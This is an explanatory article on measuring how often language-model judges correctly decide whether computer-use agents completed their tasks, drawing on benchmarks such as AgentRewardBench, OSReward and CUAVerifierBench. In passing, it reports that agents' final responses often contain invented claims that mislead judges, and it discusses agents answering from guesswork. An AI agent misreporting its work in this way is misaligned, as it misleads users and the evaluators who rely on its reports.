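# How accurately language models judge whether an agent completed its task

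## What a task-completion judge does and how its errors are counted

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software on a person's behalf. It receives an instruction, then browses websites, clicks through desktop programs or taps on a phone screen until it stops. Developers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether the agent did what the person asked. The judge reads a record of the attempt and returns a verdict of success or failure. Many published success rates depend on these verdicts, as does some of the training of new agents.

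*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 web-agent attempts with expert labels, includes a case from a simulated shopping site. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart, reported its find and stopped without checking out. A judge must answer yes or no to whether the agent completed the task. The correct answer is no, because the user asked for a purchase, but the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered yes.

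### Trajectories, judges and scripted checks

The full record of one attempt at a task is called a trajectory, or run. AgentRewardBench writes it as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where oᵢ is what the browser displayed at step i, rᵢ is the reasoning the agent wrote down, and aᵢ is the action it took. Each observation oᵢ contains a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the elements on the page. Runs can be long. The median item in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges on desktop tasks that people recorded, has 121 steps.

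A judge takes the instruction and the trajectory and returns a score, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1 (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*). Few judges read the whole trajectory, however. One of the designs in AgentRewardBench receives the agent's thoughts and actions plus the final screen. Another receives a summary of how the page changed from step to step, rates the run from 1 to 5, and counts a 4 or a 5 as success. Two judges that use the same model can therefore work from quite different evidence.

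A scripted check does the same job without a language model. It is a program, written for one task, that tests the result, such as the address of the final page, a record in a website's database or the contents of a file. For the cereal task, it could look for a completed order. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web, scores only the final state of the environment. Its checks parse office documents and inspect application databases. A judge that reads only the trajectory can't inspect these directly, so it must infer the final state from whatever the trajectory shows.

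### Why benchmarks use judges

Scripted checks are repeatable and take little compute to run, but someone has to write and maintain one for every task. XLANG, the group behind the desktop benchmark OSWorld, had about ten people spend two months working on more than 300 pieces of feedback about it. Some tasks are hard to check with a script because they have many acceptable results. For example, a spreadsheet can list its records in several orders, and a logo can satisfy the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. A script that inspects a live environment also can't check an old trajectory whose environment no longer exists.

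People can handle all of these cases, but slowly. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action of each run, and runs on which they disagreed went to two senior reviewers. Labelling 1,019 runs this way took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run. Simpler review is faster. For AgentHorizon, a vendor spent 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes per recording, checking 850 recordings against instructions they were meant to violate.

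Sun and colleagues also assembled a much larger set of nearly 100,000 judged samples for training. At 47 minutes each, human labelling would have taken close to 80,000 hours, so they used language models instead. The most accurate judge in their comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could grade all 1,019 benchmark runs for about $100. That rate is still too expensive for training runs that need millions of verdicts, which creates pressure to use cheaper, weaker judges.

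Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, note that judges of phone agents are now used both to evaluate agents and to provide reward, the signal that reinforces some behaviour in training. Different mistakes are acceptable in each use, which is one reason researchers count them in so many ways.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

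A verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. By convention a "positive" is a run that succeeded.

| | Judge accepts the run | Judge rejects the run |
|---|---|---|
| Run truly succeeded | Correct acceptance (true positive, TP) | False rejection (false negative, FN) |
| Run truly failed | False acceptance (false positive, FP) | Correct rejection (true negative, TN) |

"Truly" here means according to a reference label, which comes from human annotators or a scripted check and is sometimes open to dispute. The verdict on the cereal run was a false acceptance. All the usual measures are ratios of these four counts, or combinations of those ratios.

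| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of failed runs that the judge accepts |
| False-negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of successful runs that the judge rejects |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of successful runs that the judge accepts |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of accepted runs that really succeeded |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all runs | Share of verdicts that are right |
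| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | Mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | Agreement beyond what chance alone would give |

Recall and the false-negative rate add up to one. One minus the false-positive rate is called the true-negative rate, specificity, or fail recall. In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement, which equals accuracy when the verdict is yes or no, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the judge's verdicts were unrelated to whether the runs succeeded. If the judge accepts a share q of all runs and a share s really succeeded, then pₑ = q·s + (1 − q)·(1 − s). Many papers also report the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines precision and recall and does not count correct rejections.

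Balanced accuracy and kappa are used because plain accuracy can make a useless judge look good. Sun and colleagues built a hard test set in which 70% of the runs are failures. A judge that rejects every run without looking scores about 70% on it, and the best of the 27 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7%. The judge that rejects everything has a balanced accuracy of only 50%, compared with 69.7% for Opus, and a kappa of zero.

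### How the success rate changes the numbers

Suppose a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 reads 1,000 runs from an agent that succeeds half the time. It accepts 450 of the 500 successes and 100 of the 500 failures, so its precision is 450 / 550, or 0.82.

If the same judge grades 1,000 runs from an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, it accepts 90% of the successes (90 of 100) and 20% of the failures (180 of 900). Its precision is 90 / 270, or 0.33, so two out of three accepted runs are failures. Precision is this low because failures far outnumber successes, even though the judge's error rates are the same as before.

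| Recall 0.90, false-positive rate 0.20 | Half the runs succeed | One run in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Failures accepted | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Success rate the judge reports | 55% | 27% |

If a judge has recall R and false-positive rate F, and the agent's true success rate is s, the judge's precision equals R·s / (R·s + F·(1 − s)). The success rate s, or base rate, depends on the agent and the tasks, so precision figures from different test sets are not directly comparable. Kappa also varies with the base rate, as the table shows.

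The last row follows from a formula that Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give in *Balanced Accuracy* for any judge of this kind. The reported success rate is R·s + F·(1 − s), where s is the agent's true success rate, R is the share of successes the judge marks as successes, and F is the share of failures it marks as successes. The judge in the table overstates the success rate of agents that succeed less than two-thirds of the time and understates it for agents that succeed more often. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) puts the threshold at 75% for a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1.

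The base-rate effect is large in real data. In AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o judge that read the final accessibility tree had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, and 63.0% on WorkArena++, a set of more complex tasks on the same software. By the expert labels, agents succeeded in about 58% of the WorkArena runs and 15% of the WorkArena++ runs. The judge also became worse at recognising success, with recall falling from 94.6% to 55.8%. Its false-positive rate, calculated from the published figures, was similar on both sets, at about 7% on WorkArena (only 2 of 27 failures) and about 6% on WorkArena++. If agents had succeeded as often on WorkArena++ as on WorkArena, the judge's error rates on WorkArena++ would have given a precision of about 93%, so nearly all of the fall in precision comes from the scarcity of successes.

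For the same reason, the names that papers give to error rates need to be read with care. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had marked as successful, judged 8 of them to be failures, and reported a false-positive rate of about 0.27. Because all 30 runs had been marked as successful, this figure is one minus precision by the definitions above. It does not measure the share of failed runs that the annotators had marked as successful.

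In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for computer-use agents, annotators re-scored 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. Of the accepted runs, 475 were full successes, a precision of 99.0%. Of the rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) were full successes, and the paper calls this share the false-negative rate. The term usually means the share of all true successes that the judge rejects, which depends on how often the judge accepts runs. If it accepted half of all runs, these counts would imply a false-negative rate of about 5%; if it accepted one in ten, about 32%. The paper's figures for overall agreement (97.0%) and kappa (0.94) do account for this, because the researchers reweighted the two samples to the judge's real acceptance rate.

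Collot and colleagues conclude that balanced accuracy should decide which judge to use. They start from the formula for the reported success rate, which implies that the judge reports the true difference between two agents multiplied by R − F, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference. In their simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were far worse than any that people would use, and the size of the advantage may differ for real judges.

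The argument also assumes that the purpose is to compare agents. Someone who trains only on the runs a judge accepts cares more about how many of those runs failed, which is why AgentRewardBench uses precision as its main measure. Precision is a sensible choice as long as the test runs resemble the runs to be filtered, including in how often they succeed.

### High recall with many false acceptances

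A judge can score reasonably well on two common measures and still miss many failures. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges on about 1,300 web and desktop runs. They compared the models' verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' scripted checks, some of which they had repaired. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 68% and accepted 94% of the successful runs, but it also accepted 45% of the failed ones.

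Accuracy can be written as a weighted mean, s · recall + (1 − s) · (1 − false-positive rate), where s is the share of runs that succeeded. The three published figures fit a success rate of about one-third. If 100 of 300 runs succeeded, the judge would accept 94 of the successes and reject 110 of the 200 failures, which makes 204 correct verdicts, or 68%. It would also accept the other 90 failures, so of the 184 runs it accepted, only 94, or about 51%, would be real successes. High recall doesn't prevent these errors, because a judge can achieve it by accepting nearly every run.

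Newer models can also have high recall while accepting many failed runs. Two open-weight models from 2026 were given whole trajectories in one request on the difficult part of AgentHorizon. Qwen 3.5 9B accepted 91% of the successful runs and 51% of the failed ones, while Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B accepted 95% and 56%. Lù and colleagues had selected these items because other models often got them wrong, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models judge ordinary runs. Still, recall alone would not have shown that both models accepted more than half of the failed runs.

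Two judges can have nearly the same accuracy and kappa but differ in how often they accept failures and reject successes, so both error rates are needed to compare them. Rosset and colleagues tested several judges on 140 web runs with human outcome labels. WebJudge, which picks out the most relevant screenshots before deciding, ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and reached an accuracy of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.44. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, which looks at all the screenshots up to a limit, ran on GPT-5.2 and reached 0.70 and 0.43. WebJudge accepted 22% of the failures and rejected 33% of the successes, while the WebVoyager judge accepted 10% and rejected 44%. The WebVoyager judge is therefore much safer for filtering training data, although it discards more good runs.

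## What counts as completing a task, and how far people agree

A person who supplies the reference label for a run must first decide what "done" means, and research groups define it differently. Some of a judge's apparent errors are disagreements about the definition.

### Outcome, process and side effects

Rosset and colleagues give each run two labels. The outcome label says whether the run achieved the user's goal, and their test is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label says how well the agent acted, given what it could control. It comes from a rubric, a list of criteria worth a set number of points each:

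process score = points earned / points available

The score includes only the criteria that apply to the run. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the right search, 7 of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77, just under the 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues require for a process success. If there had been no direct flights, the seat-price criterion would have been left out of both the points earned and the points possible.

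The process and outcome labels differ mainly when the environment stops the agent. An agent that meets a login wall, has no credentials and clearly reports the problem gets full process credit, but the outcome is still a failure because the user didn't get what they asked for. An agent loses process points for mistakes within its control, such as choosing the wrong date or giving up after one attempt.

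Researchers differ on whether side effects, which are changes the user didn't ask for, count against success. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues ask annotators about them in a separate question, so an agent that buys several irrelevant products is flagged for side effects whether or not its run is labeled a success. Rosset and colleagues count them in the outcome. They fail a run if the agent adds a warranty when the user wanted only the product, because the user would not forgive the addition. Sun and colleagues rate each successful run for "alignment", and a run with a lasting unrequested change scores 0 out of 1 but remains a success. Of the 440 successful runs in their data, one had a lasting side effect and 59 had minor or reversed ones.

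| Case | Outcome, Rosset and colleagues | Process, Rosset and colleagues | Outcome, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user names Resy and the agent books the table on OpenTable | Success, unless the user insisted on the site | May lose points for switching silently | No specific rule |
| A login wall stops the agent, which reports it | Failure | Success | Failure |
| The agent buys the right product and an unrequested warranty | Failure | Loses some points | Can be a success, with an alignment score of 0 |
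| The agent gives a correct answer that it never looked up | Failure | Loses points | Failure |

The rule on unverified answers is the most debatable of these. Sun and colleagues tell both annotators and judges to fail a run if the agent relied on memory or guesswork, even if the answer is right. This makes sense for judges that supply training rewards, because accepting such runs would reward guessing. Users also can't tell a lucky guess from a verified fact. But a correct guess arguably still meets the user's goal, and a scripted check that compares only the final text would accept it. The rule also makes the "outcome" label depend partly on how the agent reached the outcome.

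Purchases raise a similar problem. The cereal run in AgentRewardBench failed because the agent stopped at the cart. Rosset and colleagues show a rubric for another shopping task, which ended with an instruction to buy a face wash on Amazon. Under the rubric, the agent should stop just before committing to the purchase, because the user had not expressly authorised payment. An agent that stopped at checkout could therefore pass under this rubric but fail under a literal reading of "buy".

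Sometimes the benchmark that supplied the task has its own definition of success. One phone task in the collection by Wang and colleagues is "Start chatting in message." The source benchmark counts opening the screen for a new conversation as success, so a run that did only that is labeled a success. Judges that expected a sent message rejected the run, and their rejections were counted as false.

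### How researchers collect labels, and how often people agree

Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the runs in AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.). They reviewed screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, could open the environment when the screenshots were not enough, and discussed ambiguous runs until they settled on a label. AgentRewardBench reports 89.3% agreement between annotators, based only on the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena (tasks on copies of common websites), which a second annotator also labelled. This figure is not direct evidence about the other three agents or the other four benchmarks.

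Wang and colleagues recruited nine graduate students to label MobileJudgeBench, their set of 931 phone runs. Two to four of them judged each run independently, using a video replay and a step-by-step viewer. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and discussed the cases where they disagreed.

OSReward's annotators tried out the applications before labelling and had to write down a reason for every verdict. All three annotators agreed on 75% of 1,128 runs, which is equivalent to 83.3% agreement between pairs. The other 282 runs went to senior reviewers. Sun and colleagues discarded 109 runs with quality problems instead of forcing a label on them, leaving 1,019 in the benchmark.

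For CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues hired annotators through Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents. The annotators practised on ten runs with known answers and then labelled 106 runs on live websites by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Each run had two annotators, with a third to break ties. The two agreed on outcomes 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.57) and on process 72.8% of the time (kappa 0.45), which suggests that people find it harder to judge whether an agent acted well than whether it completed its task.

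Only Rosset and colleagues give a kappa for outcomes. We can estimate it for the other datasets by assuming that each annotator marked runs successful about as often as they are marked successful in the final labels.

| Dataset | Annotators per run | Agreement on outcome | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues) | 1, with a second for one subset | 89.3% | about 0.78 (estimate) |
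| MobileJudgeBench (Wang and colleagues) | 2–4 | 88.4% | about 0.77 (estimate) |
| OSReward (Sun and colleagues) | 3 | 83.3% | about 0.66 (estimate) |
| CUAVerifierBench (Rosset and colleagues) | 2 | 79.6% | 0.57 (published) |

Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.797, well above the 0.66 that their raw agreement implies. Across the datasets in the table, about one verdict in ten to one in five depends on who the annotator is. The table doesn't show which annotators were most careful, because the runs, agents and rules differ between datasets.

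### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement between people limits how accurate a judge can appear. Suppose two annotators each give the right label with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 88.4% therefore gives a ≈ 0.94. Measured against one such annotator, a perfect judge would score about 94%, and a judge as good as the annotators would score 88.4%. At the agreement rate in CUAVerifierBench, a perfect judge would score about 88%.

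Discussion and extra readers make the final labels more accurate, so a judge can match those labels more often than two people match each other. If the three OSReward annotators had made mistakes independently, each would have been right about 91% of the time, and their majority vote about 98% of the time. The best judge tested by Wang and colleagues reached 90.9%, above the 88.4% agreement between annotators, but it isn't necessarily better than a careful human reader.

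Assuming that readers make mistakes independently is optimistic, because a run that misleads one reader will often mislead the next. When Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 candidates for their hard test set, they found that 18 labels (about 5%) were wrong, even though those runs had already been through the first round of labelling and review.

Label errors also distort some measures much more than others. Suppose 150 of 1,000 runs succeeded, and annotators mislabel 6% of the successes and 6% of the failures. They call 9 successes failures and 51 failures successes, so the labels contain 192 successes. A perfect judge accepts the 150 real successes, which include only 141 of those 192. Its measured recall is therefore only 73%, while its measured false-positive rate is about 1%. On tasks where agents seldom succeed, label errors can thus make a strict judge seem to reject many good runs.

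### What happens when someone looks again

The 8 successes that Rosset and colleagues rejected in AgentRewardBench came from a sample of 30 runs in which the agent had stopped by itself within the step limit. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open a listing with a picture of a desktop screenshot but opened a mattress listing with a phone screenshot, so the original label looks like a plain mistake. Some of the other rejections may be due to the stricter outcome guidelines that the new reader applied. The count also comes from one person's verdicts, and with only 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of rejected successes is about 14% to 44%.

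In the Browserbase experiment, annotators first judged each run without seeing the judge's output. They then saw its verdict and rubric scores and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. All but one of the 34 changes brought the annotator into agreement with the judge.

One explanation is that the judge found errors that people had missed. An annotator described a search for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters, so the run looked correct, but the filtered results included a cheaper car than the one it chose. In another run, the agent found a list of Brooklyn maps but never gave it to the user. Anyone can confirm both mistakes from the record.

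The other explanation is anchoring, in which people move towards a verdict because they have seen it. Rosset and colleagues describe no comparison group that looked again without the judge's output, or that saw deliberately wrong verdicts. The direction of the changes doesn't show which explanation is right either. The judge accepted only about 16% of this agent's runs on the full benchmark, so annotators who deferred to it would also have moved mostly from success to failure.

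Some changes fit neither explanation neatly. The same annotator first accepted an answer listing the services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, then rejected it after noticing that no screenshot showed them. The judge's assessment led the annotator to change standards and require evidence, but it did not show that the answer was false.

Annotators held their position in nearly half of their disputes with the judge. The number of runs on which their combined label differed from the judge's verdict fell from about 22 to about 10. Some of the 34 changes evidently corrected real errors that the judge had caught, but the experiment can't show how many.

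This matters because the paper's headline results for these 106 runs use the labels given after annotators had seen the judge's output.

| Outcome labels, Browserbase runs | Before seeing the judge | After seeing the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Kappa, judge and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa, two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |
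| Judge's false-negative rate | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Agreement between annotators rose from 79.6% to 82.5% in the second stage, but kappa fell. This happened because annotators labelled fewer runs as successes, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to about 63%.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The judge's kappa with people, averaged over three runs, is 0.58, compared with 0.53–0.57 between annotators. However, the 0.58 is based on revised labels, which had moved towards the judge's. On the labels people gave first, the judge's kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, so the conclusion fails. Even these first labels were not fully independent of the judge, because annotators could already see its list of criteria, though not its scores. The comparison with rival judges on this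 dataset is also flawed, because it measures every judge against the revised labels.

The judge's false acceptance rate is low, at 4–5%, with either set of labels. It rejects nearly two-thirds of good runs according to the labels from the first stage, but only about one-third according to those from the second. The paper's other test set, 140 runs labelled in-house, gives a kappa of 0.64, but the designers also used that set to compare versions of the judge.

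### Scripted checks as an alternative reference

Scripted checks can't be influenced by a judge, but they also make errors. Lù and colleagues compared the official checks of five benchmarks with expert labels. The checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful.

One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The reply was correct and a person would accept it, but it failed because the check required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

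Such errors affect some agents more than others. On WebArena, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 55.1% according to experts and 30.8% according to the checks. For an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 33.3% and 29.5%. The Qwen agent ranked above the GPT-4o agent under the checks but below it in the experts' judgments.

The experts may have labelled some failures as successes, as the re-examined sample suggests. If 8 in 30 of all the labelled successes were failures, and the checks rejected all of these, the checks' recall would be about 76%. Even in this most favourable case, the checks would miss nearly a quarter of the actual successes.

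The checks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, are less strict. Wang and colleagues compared them with their own human labels and found 94.6% accuracy, 98.6% precision and 87.2% recall. AndroidWorld's programs inspect the state of the device, whereas many WebArena checks match text, which probably explains part of the difference. The labels may also contribute, since some of them follow the source benchmark's own definition of success.

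An overly strict check makes judges look too lenient. Suppose a perfect judge graded 1,000 runs, split as in AgentRewardBench into 273 successes and 727 failures. At the error rates above, the checks would reject about 817 runs, made up of 697 failures and 120 real successes. The perfect judge would accept those 120, so a researcher who trusted the checks would report that it had accepted 15% of failed runs.

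Andrade and colleagues used scripted checks as their reference, and found several faults in those of VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. Some checks parsed text wrongly, while others required something the task had not asked for or contained a wrong reference answer. The researchers corrected the unambiguous faults. When they applied the revised checks to runs that another group had labelled by hand, the results matched the human labels almost perfectly. The researchers also fixed bugs in the websites themselves, because a run that ends on a "page not found" error is easy to recognise as a failure and makes a judge look more accurate than it is.

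Desktop checks need the same caution. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checks on roughly a quarter of desktop verdicts. They attribute this largely to judges accepting failed runs, but note that the checks are imperfect and that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the agreement rate. A person would have to inspect the disputed runs to tell how much of the disagreement comes from errors by the judges and how much from errors in the checks.

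## Error rates on web tasks

In 2024 two research groups published judges that could grade many kinds of web task without a script, and both reported more than 80% agreement with their reference labels. In later tests on other runs, similar judges made many more false acceptances than one would expect from those figures.

### The judges of 2024

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, gave a judge the instruction, the agent's list of actions and the final screenshot. In one version, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, judged from the screenshot directly. In another, a smaller vision model described the screenshot in words, and a language model judged from the description. The smaller model did not receive the instruction, because including it made the model more likely to describe things that were not on the page.

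The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with WebArena's scripted checks on runs by a GPT-4 agent. The two-step judge with GPT-4 matched the checks on 82.1% of runs, GPT-4V on 80.6%, and a two-step judge made entirely of open-weight models on 74.4%.

However, the agent succeeded on only 15.6% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have matched the checks about 84% of the time. All of the judges scored below that. Compared with rejecting everything, a judge gains one correct verdict for each success it accepts and loses one for each failure it accepts, so fewer than half of the runs that each judge accepted were successes according to the checks. The true share was probably higher, because WebArena's checks reject many runs that people consider successful.

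The other judge came with WebVoyager, which He and colleagues released in 2024 as a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. The judge also used GPT-4V, but it received all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, not the full list of actions. According to Rosset and colleagues, it agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks in the original test, with a kappa of 0.70, about the same as between the human annotators.

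This is stronger evidence than the WebArena figures. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance, (0.853 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 51%. Chance agreement is that low only if about 30% to 70% of the runs succeeded, so a judge that rejected every run would have scored at most 70%. The agreement of 85.3% and kappa of 0.70 also imply that the judge's false-positive rate in that test was at most about one-third.

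### AgentRewardBench: twelve judges on five benchmarks

Lù and colleagues ran a broader test with AgentRewardBench. Its 1,302 runs come from WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena, WorkArena++ and AssistantBench, a set of research tasks on the open web. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers set aside 196 runs for development and scored 12 judges on the other 1,106.

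Two of the judges, both called AER, follow the design by Pan and colleagues but use the newer GPT-4o. One reads a description of the final screen and the other reads the screenshot. NNetNav reads a summary of how the page changed. Lù and colleagues designed the other nine, each of which makes a single request containing the agent's actions and reasoning, plus either the final accessibility tree or the final screenshot.

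| Judge | View of the final page | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Accessibility tree | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
| AER (GPT-4o) | Description of the screen | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% |
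| AER (GPT-4o) | Screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
| NNetNav (Llama 3.3) | Summary of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, R·s·(1 − P) / (P·(1 − s)), where P is precision, R is recall and s is the true success rate. It comes from rearranging the earlier formula for precision. By the expert labels, about 295 of the 1,106 runs succeeded and 811 failed. The GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree accepted 245 of the successes. These made up 69.8% of everything it accepted, so it accepted 351 runs in total, including 106 failures, or 13% of the 811. The five judges missing from the table used GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5-VL and accepted between 14% and 20% of the failures.

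No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. Lù and colleagues describe this as 30% of trajectories being wrongly marked as successful, but the best judge wrongly accepted only about 10% of all runs. With 351 accepted runs, the 95% confidence interval for that judge's precision is about 65% to 75%, so 70% isn't a meaningful cutoff. The test can't reliably rank the leading judges, though NNetNav is clearly worse than the rest.

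The false-positive rate also varies widely between benchmarks. The published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the counts for the GPT-4o judge that read the accessibility tree.

| Source of the runs | Failed runs | Failures accepted | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 191 | 45 | 24% | 70.2% |
| VisualWebArena | 197 | 40 | 20% | 63.0% |
| WorkArena | 27 | 2 | 7% | 94.6% |
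| WorkArena++ | 296 | 17 | 6% | 63.0% |
| AssistantBench | 100 | 2 | 2% | 77.8% |

The judge marked more than a fifth of the failed attempts on WebArena and VisualWebArena as successful. Its overall false-positive rate is only 13% because nearly half of the failed attempts came from WorkArena++ and AssistantBench, where it rarely made this mistake. Precision doesn't reflect this difference between benchmarks. It is 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, although the false-positive rate is more than three times as high on VisualWebArena.

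The overall rate is low probably in part because many of the failures were easy to recognise. Rosset and colleagues found that the agent ran out of steps in 707 of the 1,302 runs in AgentRewardBench. Of those 707 runs, 663 were failures, and they made up 70% of all failures in the benchmark. An agent that is still working when it reaches the step limit has usually not announced that it is finished, so a judge has little reason to accept the run.

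That leaves 283 failures in which the agent stopped by itself. If the GPT-4o judge had rejected every run that reached the limit, all of its false acceptances would be among these 283, and its false-positive rate on them would be about 44%. This is an upper bound, since the judge may also have wrongly accepted some runs that reached the limit. Still, it suggests that the rate would be well above 13% for an agent that nearly always stops by itself.

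### WebJudge

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced a judge called WebJudge to fix two problems with earlier designs. A judge that sees only the final screenshot misses what happened before it, and a judge that sees every screenshot may receive more than it can handle. WebJudge works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
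2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, then decides whether the run succeeded.

The second step needs one request per screenshot, which becomes expensive for long runs. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to select the screenshots, so each run needs only two requests to a large model.

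WebJudge agreed with human labels about 85% of the time on runs by six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. Rosset and colleagues report 85.7% agreement for WebJudge running on OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge in the same test.

Xue and colleagues also report that success rates based on WebJudge's verdicts differed from those based on human labels by only 3.8 percentage points on average. A judge can make many errors and still produce a small gap, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. For example, *StructAgent* (2026) compared a WebJudge-style judge, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, with human labels on 150 runs. The judge accepted 7 failures and rejected 14 successes, so 14% of its verdicts were wrong, but its count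 of successes was only 7 runs too low, a gap of 4.7 percentage points.

*StructAgent* lists the judge's false positives as 4.7%, which is 7 divided by all 150 runs. The false-positive rate as defined here is 7 divided by the number of failed runs. It would be 9% if half of the runs failed and 23% if a fifth did.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final response by design, because Xue and colleagues found that these responses often contain invented claims that mislead a judge, and some agents don't return one at all. As a result, WebJudge can't detect when the response is wrong or missing. The annotators also worked from the instruction, the actions and the screenshots, so their labels may have missed some of the same errors.

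### The 2026 retest

Rosset and colleagues retested the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge on CUAVerifierBench, which has two sets of runs by Fara-7B. The 140 runs labelled in-house contain 81 successes and 59 failures. The 106 runs labelled by Browserbase's annotators use tasks from Online-Mind2Web and contain 17 successes and 89 failures. They tested each judge with its usual model and then, with the same prompts, with the newer GPT-5.2.

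| Judge and model | False-positive rate, 140 runs | False-negative rate, 140 runs | Balanced accuracy, 140 runs | False-positive rate, 106 runs | False-negative rate, 106 runs | Balanced accuracy, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 66% | 60% | 12% | 64% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 73% | 28% | 18% | 77% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 73% | 40% | 12% | 74% |
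| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 68% | 26% | 29% | 73% |

With their usual models, both judges accepted many failures. The WebVoyager judge accepted about 68 of the 106 runs, but only 15 of those were successes, a precision of 22%. WebJudge accepted about 51, also including 15 successes. The samples are small, but the WebVoyager judge's false-positive rate is still high, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 69%.

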